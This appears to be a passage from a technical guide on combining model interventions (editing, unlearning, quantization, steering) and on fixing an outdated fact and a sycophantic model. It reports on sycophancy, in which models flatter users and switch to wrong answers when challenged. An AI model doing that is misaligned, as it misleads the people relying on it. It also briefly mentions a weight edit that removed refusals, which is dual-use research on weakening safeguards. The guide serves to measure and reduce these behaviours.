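Developers often need more than one change. They might correct a fact, remove dangerous knowledge and then compress the model to run on a phone. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, tested 417 such combinations, mainly on Llama 3 8B. They applied each pair in both orders. If $\kappa_{ij}$ is the success of one intervention when $i$ comes before $j$, their two measures at fixed settings are

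$$\text{error} = 1 - \max(\kappa_{ij}, \kappa_{ji}), \qquad \text{order sensitivity} = |\kappa_{ij} - \kappa_{ji}|$$

The table shows the success rate of model edits, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the better order and in the worse one. GPTQ and AWQ compress a model by storing each weight in fewer bits (four here), and Wanda sets a quarter of the weights to zero.

| Combined with | Edits by fine-tuning | Edits by MEMIT | Edits by LoRA |
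|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | 0.99 or 0.95 | 0.93 or 0.92 | 1.00 or 0.92 |
| GPTQ | 0.79 or 0.43 | 0.84 or 0.81 | 0.58 or 0.21 |
| Wanda | 0.99 or 0.96 | 0.95 or 0.71 | 0.95 or 0.87 |
| Unlearning by gradient difference | 0.99 or 0.32 | 0.93 or 0.53 | 1.00 or 0.44 |
| Unlearning by RMU | 1.00 or 0.99 | 0.97 or 0.96 | 1.00 or 1.00 |

The best order for compression and other interventions depended on the methods used. Editing usually worked better before GPTQ but after AWQ or pruning, while unlearning generally worked better before compression. General benchmarks did not show these effects. With MEMIT editing and Wanda pruning, the order changed edit success by 0.24 but had almost no effect on MMLU exam scores. A developer who compresses an edited model should therefore test the edit again afterwards.

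Later training can also weaken an intervention. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, wrote steering into the weights of five models and then trained them further for ordinary purposes. An edit that removed refusals lost 69% of its effect on average after supervised fine-tuning, but only 2% after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Only 0.4% of the edit to the weights was reversed, so the model had apparently learned another way to refuse. Checking that the edit was still in the weights would have missed this change in behaviour.

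Steering vectors can be easier to combine. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) found that adding two directions, such as one for language and one for brevity, could work if each was added at the layer where it worked best. This was an earlier layer for language and a middle layer for brevity, and the two directions were nearly at right angles. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) trained gates to adjust each direction's strength to the context, which preserved more general knowledge than constant strengths.

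### Choosing by need

The starting points in the table are judgements based on this evidence and the results from editing, fine-tuning and unlearning. Nobody has tested the table as a whole.

| Need | Try first | Alternative | Main risk to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A temporary change, or one that will soon need updating | Prompt | Steering | Users arguing the model out of it |
| One permanent fact, with little data | Single model edit | Fine-tuning on rewordings | Wrong answers about the same subject |
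| One permanent fact whose consequences matter | Fine-tuning on varied documents | Stating the fact in the prompt | The fact appearing in unrelated answers |
| A permanent change to a broad trait | Fine-tuning on contrasting examples and ordinary data | Steering | Changes in unrelated behaviour |
| Adding a topic, style or format | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Small models that follow instructions poorly |
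| Stopping a behaviour | Prompt, then fine-tuning | Steering or directional ablation | Losing similar behaviour that should stay |
| Removing knowledge from the weights | Filtering or gradient masking in the original training | Unlearning, then distillation | Recovery after brief retraining |
| Access to text only | Prompt | The provider's fine-tuning service | Changes when the provider updates the model |
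| Access to activations, but too little data or compute for training | Prompt plus steering | Steering alone | Incoherent text |
| Side effects would be very costly | The weakest change that meets the target | No change | Failures too rare for the tests to find |

Several rows may apply at once. Starting with access and permanence is easiest because they rule out options completely. The more harm side effects could do, the more testing the remaining options need. Zhang and colleagues organise their survey around locating a mechanism, steering it and improving the model. A developer can often skip the first step, since prompting and ordinary fine-tuning don't require it.

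### The outdated fact

For the model that still names Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico, the first choice is to put the current president's name in the prompt, either permanently or through a search step when a question needs it. The name will go out of date again when Claudia Sheinbaum's term ends, and changing a line of text is easier than retraining. In the GPT-J comparison, the model also handled the consequences of a new fact much better when the fact was in the prompt than when the model was edited.

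The prompt is most likely to fail a test in which a user argues with the model. The developer could run 100 conversations in which a user insists for four turns that López Obrador is still president, and reject the prompt if the model agrees in more than five of them. The developer should also reject it if the model can't use the fact that Sheinbaum is president to answer a further question, such as which city the president was born in, or if the model says that she was president in 2020.

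If the prompt fails, or the developer plans to release the weights, the developer can instead fine-tune the model on varied documents. Real news articles and biographies could replace many of the synthetic ones. This fact should be easier to implant than most of the facts Slocum and colleagues used, because it is true and conflicts only with older text. But fine-tuning may take a lot of training for one name. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* used 10,000 documents per fact for its fully trained comparison models, so it would make sense to update many facts in one round of training.

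The developer should reject the fine-tuned model if Sheinbaum's name appears in unrelated answers, or if answers about earlier presidents and other countries change by more than a preset limit. The developer should consider a single model edit only if there is too little text or compute for training. The edited model must pass the same tests in free text, where edits that looked nearly perfect on standard tests have often failed.

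### The flattering model

A developer who hosts the model should again start with an instruction. The developer might tell the model to check a claim before agreeing with it, to praise only specific merits, and to change an answer only when the user gives a reason or evidence. The evidence for prompting is weaker here than for facts, because AxBench and the study by Bhalla and colleagues tested adding content rather than suppressing a behaviour, but an instruction still takes little effort to try.

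The intervention should count as a failure if excess praise falls by less than half on held-out conversations, if the model corrects noticeably fewer of its mistakes when given evidence, or if it stops giving deserved praise. It should also count as a failure if a user can bring back the flattery just by asking for encouragement.

Several recent papers report promising results from steering models to reduce sycophancy. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports less sycophancy in all 30 configurations tested, including a fall from 76.5% to 24.3% in one, but the rate was still near 25% in the three best models. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), steering attention heads reduced how often two models switched to a wrong answer when challenged, from 51.7% to 25.0% in one but only from 40.7% to 34.4% in the other. *Playing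 Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that ready-made directions for critical personas could rival directions computed specifically for sycophancy, and using them would avoid having to collect examples.

Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate how much steering reduces sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that part of the effect came from steering models towards a particular answer letter. When the researchers steered only the assistant's turn, this push disappeared, and sycophancy fell slightly in two models and not at all in the third.

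Balanced fine-tuning is the better fallback when the developer can train the model, because the examples can show both what should change and what should stay. The training data should pair each false claim the model should correct with a similar true claim it should accept, and each user who merely insists with one who offers evidence. It should also include deserved praise and ordinary requests. Without this balance, training a model to hold its ground can also stop it from updating on evidence. Fine-tuning is not guaranteed to work either, as the AI agents' modest results on sycophancy showed.

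The developer should reject the fine-tuned model if it does no better than the instruction, if rational updating or general accuracy falls by more than three points, or if an open-ended comparison finds an unacceptable change elsewhere. Someone who can access the activations but can't train the model could use steering alongside the instruction, starting at a low strength, and apply the same criteria. If neither option passes, keeping the instruction and accepting some flattery may be better than using a model that argues with users who are right.
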